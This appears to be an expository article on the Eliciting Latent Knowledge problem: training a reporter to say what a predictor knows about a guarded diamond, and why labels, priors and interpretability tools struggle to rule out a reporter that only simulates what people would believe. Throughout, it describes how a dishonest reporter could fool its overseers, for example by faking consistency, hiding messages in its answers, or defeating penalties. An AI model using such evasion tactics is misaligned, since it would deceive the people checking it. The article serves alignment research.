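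One possible remedy is to attach the evaluator's number to each label, so that the reporter has to reproduce the mistakes of *H*(1) when the number is 1 and those of *H*(2) when it is 2. A reporter that simulated only *H*(*M*) would then get many labels wrong. But the reporter may learn only how labels depend on the number over the range in the training data, and nobody knows what it would do with a number far outside that range, which it might, for example, treat as a clerical error.

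Labels can also come from computer simulations. A program that simulates a vault, for example, records where the diamond is. The Alignment Research Center objects that simulations realistic enough to replace training on the real world would be very hard to build. A predictor trained on both might distinguish simulated cases from real ones, and a reporter could then translate the predictor's representations honestly in the simulations and give the answers a person would give everywhere else. Machine learning could produce more realistic simulators, but someone would then have to work out where those simulators represent the diamond.

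Harder cases make the reporter more reliable. A reporter that simulates an ordinary observer misses weakness 9, while one that simulates people with the best available science misses only tampering that those people could not have recognized. With hard enough cases, the divergence could disappear. The Alignment Research Center accepts that a simulator of people with unlimited AI assistance might always be right, or might be so slow or complicated that training would never find it, but the Center knows of no argument that either will happen.

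### Whether deployment would reach the remaining cases

A developer might reply that the remaining cases will never come up in any real vault. Christiano and colleagues report that some optimists expect ontology mismatch will never cause trouble in practice. Others expect developers to manage with weaker AIs whose work people can check piece by piece, and to use those AIs to help find a better solution. In the comments on Christiano's 2021 post, one reader suggests that the number of decisions people would always get wrong, even with AI help, is "small to none". Christiano replies that he usually has this kind of oversight in mind too, but thinks it is inadequate in some cases. It might let people get a lot of useful work from AI before it failed.

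That is a safe bet only if the remaining cases are rare among the plans the AI chooses, not just among plans in general. Even if the reporter is wrong about only one random plan in a billion, a planner that considers ten million random plans before each decision has a better than 99.99% chance of finding such a plan within a thousand decisions. A search guided toward good footage could find one much sooner.

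A developer would also need to know that the predictor knows nothing useful for tampering that the best labelers don't. This is hard to check, because the reporter was supposed to reveal what the predictor knows. Forecasting tests would give some evidence. If experts using their own models can forecast the footage as well as the predictor can, the predictor probably doesn't know much that they don't. But a stronger predictor would need new tests, and Christiano and colleagues worry that methods that work on human-level AI could fail soon after AI passes that level, without much warning.

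A comment on *Notes on learning the prior* likewise says that either the gap has to be smaller than the available safety margins or something like ELK has to work. The bet on deployment looks reasonable for a system whose plans experts can check and whose forecasts they can roughly match, but much worse for the kind of vault Christiano and colleagues had in mind, where the AI is useful because it can find plans nobody understands.

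### Choosing scenes on which reporters disagree

Developers who can afford only a few expert labels should use them on scenes where the remaining candidate reporters disagree. They could train several reporters that all fit the existing labels, search for a scene on which those reporters give different answers, and ask an expert to label it. They would then discard the reporters that got it wrong and search again. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of method active learning.

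If each label eliminated half the candidates, ten labels would be enough to pick one out of a thousand. But the search has to find scenes that someone can stage. The reporters may disagree on an internal state that no scene produces, but nobody could say what the right answer would be.

Christiano and colleagues recommend a similar approach for a developer who has to act before anyone has solved the problem. They suggest training a varied set of reporters, some on a small amount of very carefully checked data and others on scenes that skilled people have made as difficult as possible for a bad reporter. They also suggest withholding some of the data from the predictor, so that it could not predict with certainty what the human evaluators could detect.

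The search will miss a scene that would fool people if all the candidates simulate people in much the same way. Selecting reporters for agreement with the others could make this worse. The Alignment Research Center points out that if training favors certain human simulators, those simulators may be the ones that agree most often.

Including a direct translator would fix this but expose a bigger problem. Once the easier alternatives are ruled out, the main alternative to the translator is a reporter that simulates the best available labeler. If the predictor is right about what happened, the two disagree only on scenes that labeler would get wrong. A labeler who answers confidently on those scenes will therefore give the simulator's answer, and a few such labels can outweigh any number of correct ones, which fit both reporters. A random sample might contain none of these scenes, but a search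 for disagreement will target them and could make the final reporter worse.

A labeler who recognizes the difficulty and declines to answer does no harm, but the training data still fit both explanations. Sometimes the owner can find the answer another way, such as by running the plan in a test vault and then going in to look for the diamond. Barnes notes that developers can train on questions whose answers they don't yet know but can discover by experiment, although she doubts that this would cover everything a model might have learned. This approach works for a fake diamond that a jeweler can examine afterwards, but not for tampering that also deceives the person who goes in to look.

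## Second view: prefer the simpler, faster or more consistent explanation

When nobody can label the scenes that separate two reporters, something other than labels has to choose between them. On a second view, a good enough prior could do this. Developers would put the prior into practice with a regularizer, which is a penalty added to the training loss. Training then minimizes

*answer loss + λ × penalty*

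where *λ* sets how much the penalty counts. If every label is correct, the direct translator and the human simulator have the same answer loss, so the one with the lower penalty wins.

Suppose each extra bit in a reporter's description halves its prior probability. A translator 10 bits shorter than the simulator is then 1,024 times as probable before any data is seen. For a translator 34 bits shorter, this prior advantage would outweigh the five mistaken labels in the earlier example, which favored the simulator by about 9.5 billion to 1.

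Christiano and colleagues looked for a penalty that would favor the translator for any predictor. For each candidate penalty, they found a counterexample, a possible predictor for which the penalty would favor the wrong reporter, although some of these counterexamples are much more convincing than others.

### Shorter reporters

The human simulator has to contain a model of how people understand the world, including how their concepts relate and how they draw conclusions from footage. The translator only needs a definition of each human concept in the predictor's terms. The translator therefore sounds shorter, and a penalty on complexity might favor it. Common training techniques such as weight decay, which keeps weights small, act roughly as such a penalty.

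The trouble is that the simulator's length depends only on the human model, while the translator's length also depends on the predictor. To take some invented numbers, suppose the human model takes 1,000,000 bits to describe and contains 10,000 concepts:

| Bits needed to define one concept in the predictor's terms | Length of translator | Length of simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
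| 100 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

Above 100 bits per concept, the penalty favors the simulator. Developers could raise that limit by training a separate reporter for a single question, such as whether the diamond is in the room. If the question involves only 10 concepts, the translator stays shorter up to 100,000 bits per concept, because the simulator still needs the whole human model to answer one question well. But with a large enough predictor, translation could require more bits per concept than that.

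Christiano and colleagues imagine a reporter that has to count the people in a room using a predictor that represents only low-level physics. Each layer between people and the predictor's variables, such as rigid bodies, molecules, atoms and fields, may make the translation longer. They admit that the example is unrealistic and that the translation can't keep getting longer forever, since the physical world has finite complexity, but they think translation may already be quite complicated for existing networks.

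The simulator could also be much shorter than the table suggests. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, an earlier post based on work with Christiano, points out that to answer people's questions, a system has to learn both its own model of the world and the human one. If it already has both, a simulator needs only a few extra bits to connect them through the footage.

### The Game of Life comparison

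Christiano and colleagues make the comparison more precise with their Game of Life example, in which people see only block counts while the predictor tracks individual cells. The people's whole model fits in a short table of objects. Besides the D, the table includes an "A", which has size 4 and stays still, and an "E", which has size 13 and moves along a row or column. A region that changes unpredictably is called "active" and sends out a D on 2% of steps.

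Suppose we ask how likely a D is to be at a certain place and time. The translator looks up the pattern of live cells that makes up a D, then adds up the probabilities the predictor assigns to histories with this pattern at that place and time. The simulator uses the same histories only to calculate the block counts. It then works out which histories of As, Ds and other objects would lead people to expect those counts.

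The translator therefore has to store a cell pattern for every object, while the simulator has to store the people's rules for how objects behave. As objects get bigger, the patterns grow in proportion to the number of cells, but the rules grow more slowly. For an irregular object of a million cells, the translator might need about a million bits. The people's table still lists only the object's size, which fits in 20 bits, and a few facts about its behavior. A very regular pattern would have a shorter description, so the counterexample depends on objects whose patterns don't compress well.

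A penalty on computing time can fail in the same world, because the translator has to check every cell in a pattern while the simulator works with block counts. Christiano and colleagues assume these counts get coarser as the objects get larger.

In *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, people know of gliders, which travel across the grid, still life, which doesn't change, and soup, which changes unpredictably. They need a glider to reach its destination undisturbed, so they protect it with thick walls of still life. An adversary then turns part of a wall into soup whose cell count stays constant. The people see the same counts as before, so a simulator reports that the wall is intact, even though the predictor's model has soup there.

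### Simplicity bias in trained networks

Developers may not need to add a penalty on complexity, because neural networks already tend to learn simple functions. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) says this tendency exists even before training, in how weights map to functions. A commenter on *Musings on the Speed Prior*, a post about penalties on computing time, argues that the most important prior is how likely a function is under the network's random starting weights.

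Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict which of several patterns a network will learn from a given amount of data. They treat the network as choosing the model *p* that minimizes

*L(p) + N × D(p)*

Here *L(p)* is the number of bits needed to describe the model, *N* is the number of training examples, and *D(p)* is the average number of extra bits needed to encode each label using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones.

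Suppose a network has to tell water birds from land birds. It could use the background, with a 1,000-bit model that wastes 0.10 bits per label, or the bird itself, with a 5,000-bit model that wastes 0.02 bits per label (these numbers are also invented). The second model takes 4,000 more bits but saves 0.08 bits per label, so it becomes the better choice after 50,000 examples. Marty and colleagues tested their theory on handwritten digits whose colors and watermarks also hinted at the label. As they added data, the networks switched from one clue to another as the theory predicts.

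If the labels are correct, *D* is the same for both reporters, so no amount of data can make up for a difference in length, and a shorter simulator stays ahead. More data could even erase a shorter translator's lead if some labels contain mistakes that the simulator predicts. Suppose the translator is 800,000 bits shorter, and five labels in every million contain a mistake that the simulator predicts at odds of 99 to 1. Each mistake favors the simulator by about 6.6 bits, for a total of 33 bits per million labels, so the simulator would overtake the translator after about 24 billion labels. Marty and colleagues describe a similar upper limit on the amount of data, beyond which a learner switches from a robust model to a more complicated one that exploits details of its training environments.

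Which explanation is simpler depends on what the network has already learned. Harris and colleagues suggest that if a language model already has a clear concept of the right answer, giving right answers may be a simpler way to fit flawed feedback than copying the flaws. They cite experiments in which a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels avoided some, but not all, of the weaker model's errors.

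An experiment by Harris and colleagues shows that what a model has already learned can also interfere. They trained a language model to judge whether a user's answer to a one-digit addition problem was correct. The prompt described how suggestible the evaluator was, and more suggestible evaluators gave a larger reward for agreeing with wrong answers. They then tested the model on a prompt describing an evaluator who was not suggestible at all, a description that never appeared in training. The model agreed with wrong answers 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without the descriptions.

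The nine runs behind that average differed only in their random seed. Six learned to use the description, while the other three kept the original model's habit of agreeing. The habit persisted in those three even though the less suggestible evaluators in training gave a higher reward for accuracy, so the training data did not leave a tie for the prior to settle.

### Faster reporters

A penalty on computing time might favor the translator, because the human simulator has to work through the human model to answer even one question. But this penalty also at first seems to fail when the predictor is large. If the predictor has 10¹³ variables, a single answer may depend on a great many of them, and even a fast operation on each one takes a long time in total.

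But although the translator has no advantage in length, it has one in speed, because it reuses the predictor's inferences while the simulator has to make its own from the footage. That takes more computation as the inferences get harder, so the translator's advantage may grow as AI improves.

This helps only if the training scenes require hard inferences. If people can easily understand every scene, the simulator stays simple and fast however large the predictor becomes. Extremely hard questions, such as what an encrypted message means, don't help either, because neither reporter could answer them.

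The useful scenes lie between these extremes. They should take a lot of computation to work out from the footage, but someone who knows what happened should be able to label them easily. For example, a developer might stage a theft that leaves dozens of small clues that fit together in only one way. The person who planned the theft can label the thief's route immediately. If the predictor has reconstructed that route to make its forecast, the translator can read it from the predictor, while the simulator has to search for it.

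Christiano and colleagues can't rule out that some dataset would give the translator a large enough advantage, and they find this more hopeful than anything they had considered before. However, the translator must do more than beat the simple version of the simulator on speed, because training may find other changes to the simulator that save more time.

*Musings on the Speed Prior* gives a more skeptical view. A strong enough penalty on time favors a lookup table that memorizes the training answers, which is fast but useless on new inputs. A milder penalty can still favor rules that generalize badly. Suppose a network learns to predict the movements of balls in a box from examples in which each ball hits only its near neighbors. A short program would check every pair of balls for collisions. A faster one would check only those neighbors, and would fail once the balls had mixed.

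Adding a penalty on length discourages both the lookup table and the neighbors-only program, but a long enough translator can then lose again. Developers would also have to balance the two penalties. Counting the logic gates in a circuit avoids this by measuring length and computation together. The author knows of no clear reason why this measure would favor the translator, and no strong reason why it wouldn't.

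Penalizing time doesn't necessarily prevent a system from learning difficult things. According to the post, the human brain can store a lot but carries out each step slowly, so it probably favors fast procedures over short ones, yet people still generalize well enough.

### Reporters that read the predictor early

The predictor computes its forecast of the footage last, and the facts about the diamond should be available earlier, so a reporter that depends on the forecast is suspect. Christiano and colleagues propose penalizing a reporter for its own computation and for all the computation that produced the numbers it reads. The penalty has to include the reporter's own computation because a reporter could otherwise avoid it by reading only the predictor's inputs and redoing the rest of the calculation.

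Suppose a thief puts a fake screen in front of the camera, takes the diamond and leaves, and the screen rips much later. If the predictor works through these events in order, the translator can answer "no, the diamond is gone" as soon as the predictor gets to the theft. The simulator's answer depends on whether a viewer will notice anything in the footage, so it has to wait until the end and gets a larger penalty.

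A more careful thief reverses the order. He first tampers with the camera so that it will always show a safe diamond, and he will take the diamond only if he can do so undetected. Once the predictor has computed the tampering, its results show that viewers will believe the diamond is safe, but not whether the thief will take it. The translator can't answer yet. A reporter that follows the "*d* or *s*" rule can immediately answer that the diamond is safe, because people will believe that it is.

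This shortcut causes no errors in training, where people's beliefs are correct, so the penalty will favor it if it ever saves time there. But the reporter still has to be able to check the diamond's real location for scenes where that is faster. Christiano and colleagues hope to use this ability. If the best reporter under some penalty contained a direct translator along with a set of shortcuts, developers could try to learn the parts separately through imitative generalization and then discard the shortcuts. In 2021, they thought it plausible, but less than 50% likely, that they could improve the penalties enough to force a typical bad reporter to use direct translation.

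### Reporters that fit only one predictor

A translator is specific to one predictor. It might check for a diamond in the room by testing whether variable 38 equals variable 187. On a predictor that arranged its variables differently, the answer would be gibberish. The simulator reads only the footage and the actions, so it works with any predictor that represents those in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore suggest a penalty that grows with the number of predictors for which a reporter's answers look plausible to people.

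The penalty can be measured in bits, as the base-2 logarithm of that number. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the simulator is 1 million bits long, the translator 10 million, and the predictor 20 million. If the simulator works with nearly all of the 2²⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ possible predictors of that length, its penalty is about 20 million bits, for a total of about 21 million. Most of the translator's description also contains information about the predictor. If that information narrows down the predictor by 9.5 million bits, the translator's penalty is 10.5 million. Its total is then 20.5 million, which is lower than the simulator's even though the translator is ten times as long.

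The simulator could avoid the penalty by storing a copy of the predictor and giving nonsensical answers whenever the predictor it is attached to doesn't match, so that it works with exactly one predictor. This wouldn't help in this example, because the copy would add 20 million bits to the simulator's length, as many as avoiding the penalty would save. But if the penalty were on time instead of length, the copy would add almost nothing to it, because the simulator could check just a few random parts of the predictor before each answer.

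The copy also adds few bits if the predictor has a short description. If the predictor were 1,000 bits long, the penalty could add at most 1,000 bits to the simulator's total, far too few to offset the translator's extra 9 million. Such a predictor could still have a huge number of variables. For example, the Game of Life has three rules but can have any number of cells, and the same physical laws apply to every atom.

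A realistic predictor would also have to include a long description of its world's starting state, including a great deal about people. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this makes the penalty work, but they don't consider the question settled.

In practice, nobody can count all the predictors that work with a reporter, so the proposed algorithm looks for a simpler predictor that works equally well with the reporter and penalizes the reporter if it finds one. A simulator could defeat this search without storing a copy, just by checking the predictor's size and giving nonsensical answers if the predictor is too small.

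### Consistent answers across scenes

All of these penalties apply to a reporter's answers about one scene at a time, or to how it computes them. A pattern across its answers might also reveal that a reporter is simulating a viewer. For example, if two scenes are nearly identical but the tampering is obvious in only one, a reporter that mentions tampering only in that scene may be doing this.

In a subtler example from Christiano and colleagues, a thief will take the diamond unless the vault stops him. Across a range of action sequences, the vault has a 1% chance of stopping him and a 1% chance of tampering with the camera so that the diamond only looks safe. Some sequences have a harmless-looking feature, *X*, such as repeatedly reading the same memory location. This can corrupt nearby memory and help the vault take control of the camera.

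The predictor represents this mechanism and gives tampering a probability of 49% when *X* is present. People can notice *X* but don't understand what it does, so they still give tampering a probability of 1%. Both give stopping the thief a probability of 1%. If we ignore the small overlap, the probability that the diamond will look safe is 49% + 1% = 50% for the predictor and 1% + 1% = 2% for people.

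The translator reports the predictor's probabilities of 49% for tampering and 1% for a diamond that really is safe. If the two events are independent, the probability of both is 0.49 × 0.01, or 0.49%.

The simulator takes only the forecast from the predictor, so it begins with a 50% chance that the diamond will look safe. It then computes what a person would conclude from that footage. To a person, tampering and a successful defense are equally likely explanations, at 1%/2% = 50% each, so the simulator reports 50% × 50% = 25% for each. A person who saw a safe-looking diamond would assign a probability of (1% × 1%)/2% = 0.5% to both events happening together, so the simulator reports 50% × 0.5% = 0.25% for that. Christiano and colleagues print 0.5% for this last figure, but their method gives 0.25%.

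| When *X* is present | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering | 49% | 25% |
| Diamond really is safe | 1% | 25% |
| Both, if the two were independent | 0.49% | 6.25% |
| Both, as reported | 0.49% | 0.25% |

The simulator reports both events together 25 times less often than it would if they were independent, because once one event explains the footage, the other is not needed to explain it. The translator's answers show no such correlation.

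In a real vault, the two events might not be independent, for example because the vault has the resources for only one of them. The simulator would still report a more negative correlation than the translator if people underestimate how often the diamond will look safe. If people overestimate it, the simulator would report a less negative correlation than the translator. Developers could find out which case applies by running the reporter on many random scenes with *X*, and then penalize the correlation they would expect from a simulator.

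### How a reporter could fake consistency

A bad reporter could start with the simulator's answers, look for suspicious correlations and adjust the answers to remove them. In this example, it could report a 29.3% chance of tampering, a 29.3% chance that the diamond really is safe, and an 8.6% chance of both. Because 0.293 × 0.293 is about 0.086, the correlation is gone. The chance of at least one of the two events is still 50%, which matches the forecast. But the owner hears that the diamond has a 29.3% chance of being safe, when the predictor's estimate is only 1%.

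To do this for every correlation that people might check, the reporter needs information about where the human model is wrong and in which direction. It could get this by running the predictor on many scenes, but that takes a lot of compute if the predictor is large. Christiano and colleagues describe a way to use less compute, with a third model that is slightly better than the human one. The human model might have size *N*, the third model 2*N* and the predictor 10¹² × *N*. The reporter could then run the third model thousands of times to find people's mistakes and still use far less compute than a translator that has to look through much of the predictor.

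Such a reporter could even look more consistent than the translator. People's beliefs contain errors, so an honest account of the world will sometimes seem odd to them. A reporter that adjusts its answers to pass their tests can avoid seeming odd.

A reporter can also be perfectly consistent without being informative. One natural test compares two ways of predicting a later state in the human model. The first moves a state of the predictor's world forward in time and then translates it into the human model, while the second translates the state first and then moves it forward by the human rules. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* notes that a map that sends every state to an empty grid always passes, because an empty grid stays empty. Labeled answers would rule out that map, but a more elaborate one could encode the whole world in some very predictable part of the human model.

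Christiano and colleagues suspect that some way of cheating always exists. Otherwise, consistency alone would determine the truth, whereas people usually need something like a preference for simple theories to choose among several consistent stories. Cheating might still take too much computation to be worthwhile, because a reporter doesn't know which of exponentially many other scenes people will compare with this one. Police use a similar difficulty when they question suspects separately. In complexity theory, a weak verifier can check far more claims by questioning two powerful provers who can't communicate than by questioning one.

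Christiano and colleagues said their argument against consistency checks was far from conclusive, and they thought some check might give the translator a large advantage. They were more excited about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent, though they had only a vague idea of how to do this.

### The 2022 prize proposals

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center offered prizes for new proposals. It received 197 and gave out 32 prizes and 24 honorable mentions, worth $274,000 in total. To win a prize, a proposal had to address every counterexample the Center had listed so far. Many proposals were new ways to penalize the simulator.

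One group would reward reporters whose answers vary more. This would count against the simulator, which gives the same answer whenever the footage is the same. But a reporter can vary its answers by using the predictor's internal state as a random seed. Suppose a viewer would be 90% sure that the diamond is safe. The reporter could use some digits of the state to pick a random number from 1 to 10 and answer that the diamond is gone whenever the number is 1. Its answers would then differ between scenes with identical footage, but those differences would have nothing to do with the diamond.

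To rule this out, other proposals would reward a reporter only if its answers help a second AI, for example to guess the predictor's internal state. An arbitrary random choice might carry information about that state, but in a form that is hard to use. The reporter could still earn the reward by encoding a message in its choice of words. Developers could prevent that by allowing only short, fixed answers and checking them for consistency, but the reporter could then encode the message in answers about things nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon. Even if developers avoid irrelevant questions, answers about whether there was tampering may leave room for a hidden message.

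Because the simulator contains a model of human judgment, developers could also penalize a reporter if another AI can easily adapt it to predict what people will do. The Center replies that a reporter could contain a scrambled version of the human model, which would still produce the simulator's answers but be very hard to adapt. If the simulator is much simpler and faster than the translator, the scrambled version can be too.

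Sam Marks, who won one of the prizes, proposed requiring a reporter's answers to change smoothly. In the Center's illustration, a thief puts up a fake screen in 1 second, and each later attempt takes half as long as the one before. The tenth takes about two thousandths of a second, and the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same event, but the simulator's answer switches from "stolen" to "safe" between them. This test depends on the predictor having similar internal states for similar events, which need not be true. For example, if the predictor describes the world in sentences, adding the word "not" barely changes its state but greatly changes what the state means.

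Several proposals would limit what the reporter can read. Adam Jermyn and Nicholas Schiefer, for example, suggested compressing the predictor's state so that it keeps enough information to answer questions but not enough to reveal what a viewer would see. But the most compact way to store answers to people's questions may be to run the human simulator first and keep only its conclusions. It isn't clear that this would be computationally feasible, and the Center expects that in practice the best compression would mix translation with simulation.

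Another idea was to make honesty useful to the predictor. The reporter would describe the situation in human terms to an AI that reasons as people do, and the predictor would use that AI's conclusions in its forecast. A simulator gains nothing from this, because it has already done the same reasoning. But an accurate description may not be the most useful one. If the predictor needs the result of a long calculation, the reporter could describe an imaginary room where a computer is running that calculation and what happens next depends on the output. The other AI would then do the calculation, and its conclusions would have almost nothing to do with the vault.

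### What a prior would need to work for every predictor

Write *C(R, M)* for the penalty that a prior gives reporter *R* when it is attached to predictor *M*, and *T(M)* for that predictor's direct translator. The prior works for every predictor if

*C(T(M), M) < C(R, M)*

for every *M*, and for every reporter *R* that fits the training answers but misreports what *M* represents in some scene the AI could bring about. It isn't enough to beat the simple human simulator. The translator also has to beat "*d* or *s*", the reporter with a random seed, the one that stores a copy of its predictor, and every other rival. If some labels are wrong, it has to win by a large enough margin to make up for them.

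Penalties on length and time can fail because the human model sets a fixed upper limit on the simulator's penalty, while nobody has found a limit for the translator's. A prior that works for every predictor therefore has to limit the translator's penalty or give competing explanations a penalty that grows at least as fast. Harder inferences, specificity and consistency checks are all attempts to increase the penalty on competing explanations.

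Christiano and colleagues also suggest a way to make the translator shorter. A reporter could contain only a few facts about diamonds, such as that they are rare, hard and sparkly, and search the predictor for something that fits, instead of defining a diamond as a particular arrangement of quarks. A few facts may be enough to single out diamonds, and everything else people know about them could be used to check the result. This reporter could be shorter than the simulator, which has to include all of those facts. But the search might instead find whatever makes people believe there is a diamond, because that would fit the same facts. Developers would need a short description of where to search that excluded this result, and Christiano and colleagues aren't sure one exists.

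*Musings on the Speed Prior* adds that developers must be able to use the prior and stay competitive, and that it must favor models that generalize well. Developers also need reason to believe that the prior favors the translator, because the impossibility theorem of Friedl and colleagues still applies if the prior favors honesty but nobody knows that it does.

In 2021, Christiano estimated about a 50% chance that some training method can elicit latent knowledge even in the worst case. He and his co-authors had first thought the main difficulty was finding any loss function that favored the translator. After working through these penalties, they were no longer sure whether there was a fundamental obstacle or only a series of technical ones.

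A developer with one particular predictor needs the inequality to hold only for that predictor, which is a much weaker requirement. But to check even this, the developer would have to estimate the length or running time of a translator that nobody has found yet.

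## Third view: intervene on the network's internals

On a third view, developers who can't label the decisive scenes and have no prior to trust can find the missing evidence inside the predictor. They can read every number in its internal state, change any of them, and run the rest of the network to see what happens to the forecast.

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) contrasts neural networks with weather, brains and economies, where nobody can measure or adjust all the small parts. Researchers can measure and adjust every part of a neural network exactly, so they can put claims about its structure to very demanding tests. They can also create conditions that never occurred in training, such as changing one internal number while holding fixed another that usually changes with it.

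### Setting the two numbers apart

The two-bit predictor's numbers, *d* (the diamond is there) and *s* (the camera shows it), are unlabeled and always equal in ordinary scenes. Suppose the predictor makes two forecasts. One is for the next frame, and the other is for what the camera would show if someone first wiped the lens, which would remove dirt or a picture stuck over it. The developers take an ordinary scene in which both numbers are 1 and change one number at a time:

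| Internal state | Next frame | Frame after wiping the lens |
|---|---|---|
| (1,1), unchanged | diamond | diamond |
| (0,1), first number changed | diamond | no diamond |
| (1,0), second number changed | no diamond | diamond |

The first number behaves as if it represents the diamond, and the second as if it represents the camera's view. Finding this out required no labeled examples of theft.

The developers can now test a reporter on the altered states. In (0,1), the direct translator outputs that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator outputs that it is there. The hybrid "*d* or *s*" also fails in (0,1), and "*d* and *s*" fails in (1,0). In a larger predictor, the developers would have to hold the forecast footage at its original values while changing *d*. Otherwise the change could remove the diamond from the footage, and a human simulator's answer would change only because the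 footage did.

All this is easy because the predictor has only two numbers, each with one function. A real predictor has many thousands, and the diamond's location may depend on most of them at once. Developers then need to define when a pattern of numbers plays the role of "the diamond is there", and they need a way to test whether a given pattern does.

### Checking an algorithm against a network

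Causal abstraction is the most developed attempt at such a definition. It compares the network with a simple algorithm whose steps people understand. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if there is a way to translate network states into the algorithm's variables so that interventions on the two have matching effects. Changing the network's state, running the network and translating the result must give the same answer as translating the change, making it in the algorithm and running the algorithm.

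Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, give a small example. The input is four numbers, each 0 or 1, in two pairs. The output is 1 if both pairs match or neither does, and 0 if only one does. The algorithm first computes *B₁*, which is 1 if the first pair matches, and *B₂*, which is 1 if the second does. It then checks whether *B₁* equals *B₂*.

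The network's first hidden layer has four units. One is positive when the first number in the first pair is larger, and another is positive when the second number is larger. The other two do the same for the second pair. The natural translation sets *B₁* to 1 when the two units for the first pair are equal, which happens only when both are zero.

To test this, researchers use an interchange intervention, which copies an internal value from one run into another. For example, the base input 0,0,1,0 gives *B₁* = 1, *B₂* = 0 and an output of 0, while the source input 0,1,0,0 gives *B₁* = 0. Copying *B₁* from the source run into the base run makes both variables 0, so the algorithm's output becomes 1. In the network, researchers copy the values of the first two units instead. The later layers then receive values indicating that both pairs differ, and the output again changes to 1.

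Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs of base and source inputs for which the two outputs match after the swap. Here, all 16 × 16 = 256 pairs match. Assigning *B₁* to only the first of the two units would give 176 matches, an accuracy of about 69%.

In larger networks, a single unit rarely represents a single concept. Researchers therefore begin with an alignment map, a reversible function that expresses the hidden state in new coordinates, and assign some of those coordinates to each variable in the algorithm. They swap the coordinates, apply the map in reverse and run the rest of the network. Distributed alignment search trains the map by gradient descent so that the network's outputs match the algorithm's after as many swaps as possible.

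For the vault, the algorithm would be a simple model of the building with a variable for the diamond. A good alignment map would show where the predictor represents that variable, and a reporter that read it from there would be a direct translator. This works only if high accuracy uniquely identifies the right location.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues tested whether the usual standards leave only one explanation, using networks small enough to check nearly every candidate. The first network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true.

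They followed two strategies. In the circuit-first strategy, they looked for a part of the network, called a circuit, that gives the right outputs when run on its own, and then interpreted each unit in it as a logic gate. In the algorithm-first strategy, they started with a formula for XOR and looked for units that play the role of its intermediate steps, testing candidates with interchange interventions.

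In the XOR network, 85 circuits reproduced the output perfectly. They had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations each, or about 45,500 in total. For the algorithm-first strategy, Méloux and colleagues tried only two formulas, and both had perfect accuracy. The two formulas could fit onto the network in 159 ways in total.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first strategy and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first strategy. These medians exclude networks with no valid explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid alignment, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. The circuit counts are lower bounds because the search skipped the densest circuits.

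Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the counts, but the decrease stopped being significant after four gates. The problem also appeared in a network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Méloux and colleagues could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits.

Some of these competing explanations barely differ. In another XOR network, 4 of 56 candidate formulas passed. Two of them, "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)", used the same units and expressed the same condition with the negations moved. Other differences matter more. Either of two units could stand for "at least one" in the first formula, so a developer who wanted to read or change that variable would have to choose between them.

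It is less clear whether such rivals would diverge on new inputs. XOR has only four possible inputs, and training covered all of them, with a little random noise. Méloux and colleagues also trained 100 networks with some inputs more common than others. More lopsided training produced more circuits but made no significant difference to the algorithm-first counts. But they did not compare rival explanations of one network on inputs outside its training distribution. Their counts show that the standards are too weak to pick one explanation, but don't measure how often a wrong pick would cause trouble.

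The circuit standard is particularly weak because it requires only that part of the network be enough to produce the output. It doesn't test what happens to the whole network when someone changes a unit outside the circuit. Méloux and colleagues suggest requiring explanations to account for the parts they leave out. They also consider a pragmatic answer: several explanations are acceptable if each one lets people predict and control the network well enough, whether or not there is a single true one. That answer wouldn't help much in the vault if the explanations disagreed about where the diamond is.

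### Any algorithm, any network

A more powerful alignment map makes things worse because it can find variables that a system never computed as separate steps. Geiger and colleagues describe a second circuit for the task with two pairs. It computes whether the first pair matches and, separately, the final answer, but has no step for whether the second pair matches (*B₂*). The second pair matches exactly when the first result equals the final answer, so a reversible change of variables turns this circuit into the original one. An alignment map that allows this change can therefore find *B₂* in the second circuit.

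Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved a general version. If alignment maps can be any reversible function, then any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that performs the task, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
- Different inputs always produce different hidden states, in every layer.
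- In every layer, some hidden state leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to fit the algorithm's steps in order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- The network gives the right answer on every input.

The theorem covers interventions that insert values the network produces on actual inputs or after earlier interventions of this kind. Sutter and colleagues prove that, if rounding is ignored, transformers (the networks behind most language models) satisfy the second assumption with probability 1 at the start of training.

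In the proof, the alignment map carries out the algorithm, and the network supplies little more than an encoded copy of the input and a way to produce outputs. Since every input has its own hidden state, a sufficiently complicated map can recover the input from the state, compute the variable the algorithm needs, and put it in a separate coordinate. The other coordinates keep the remaining information. After a swap, the inverse map must turn the mixed coordinates back into a hidden state. By the third assumption, some hidden state always leads to the output the algorithm requires, so the inverse map can be defined to return that state.

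If developers allow every reversible map, finding a "diamond" variable in the predictor proves nothing, because they could also find a variable for what a viewer would believe, or for almost anything else in an algorithm that makes the right forecasts.

The theorem guarantees only that such a map exists, not that anyone could learn it from data. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps on real networks. In one experiment, language models from the Pythia family had to finish short stories about two people. For example, if Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to somebody, the missing last word is "Juana". The algorithm had one intermediate variable, for the order of the names. With a flexible nonlinear map, the alignment was perfect or nearly perfect for models of every size that still had random weights, before any training. The alignment was also good for two small models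 that never learned the task. This result goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network gets the answers right.

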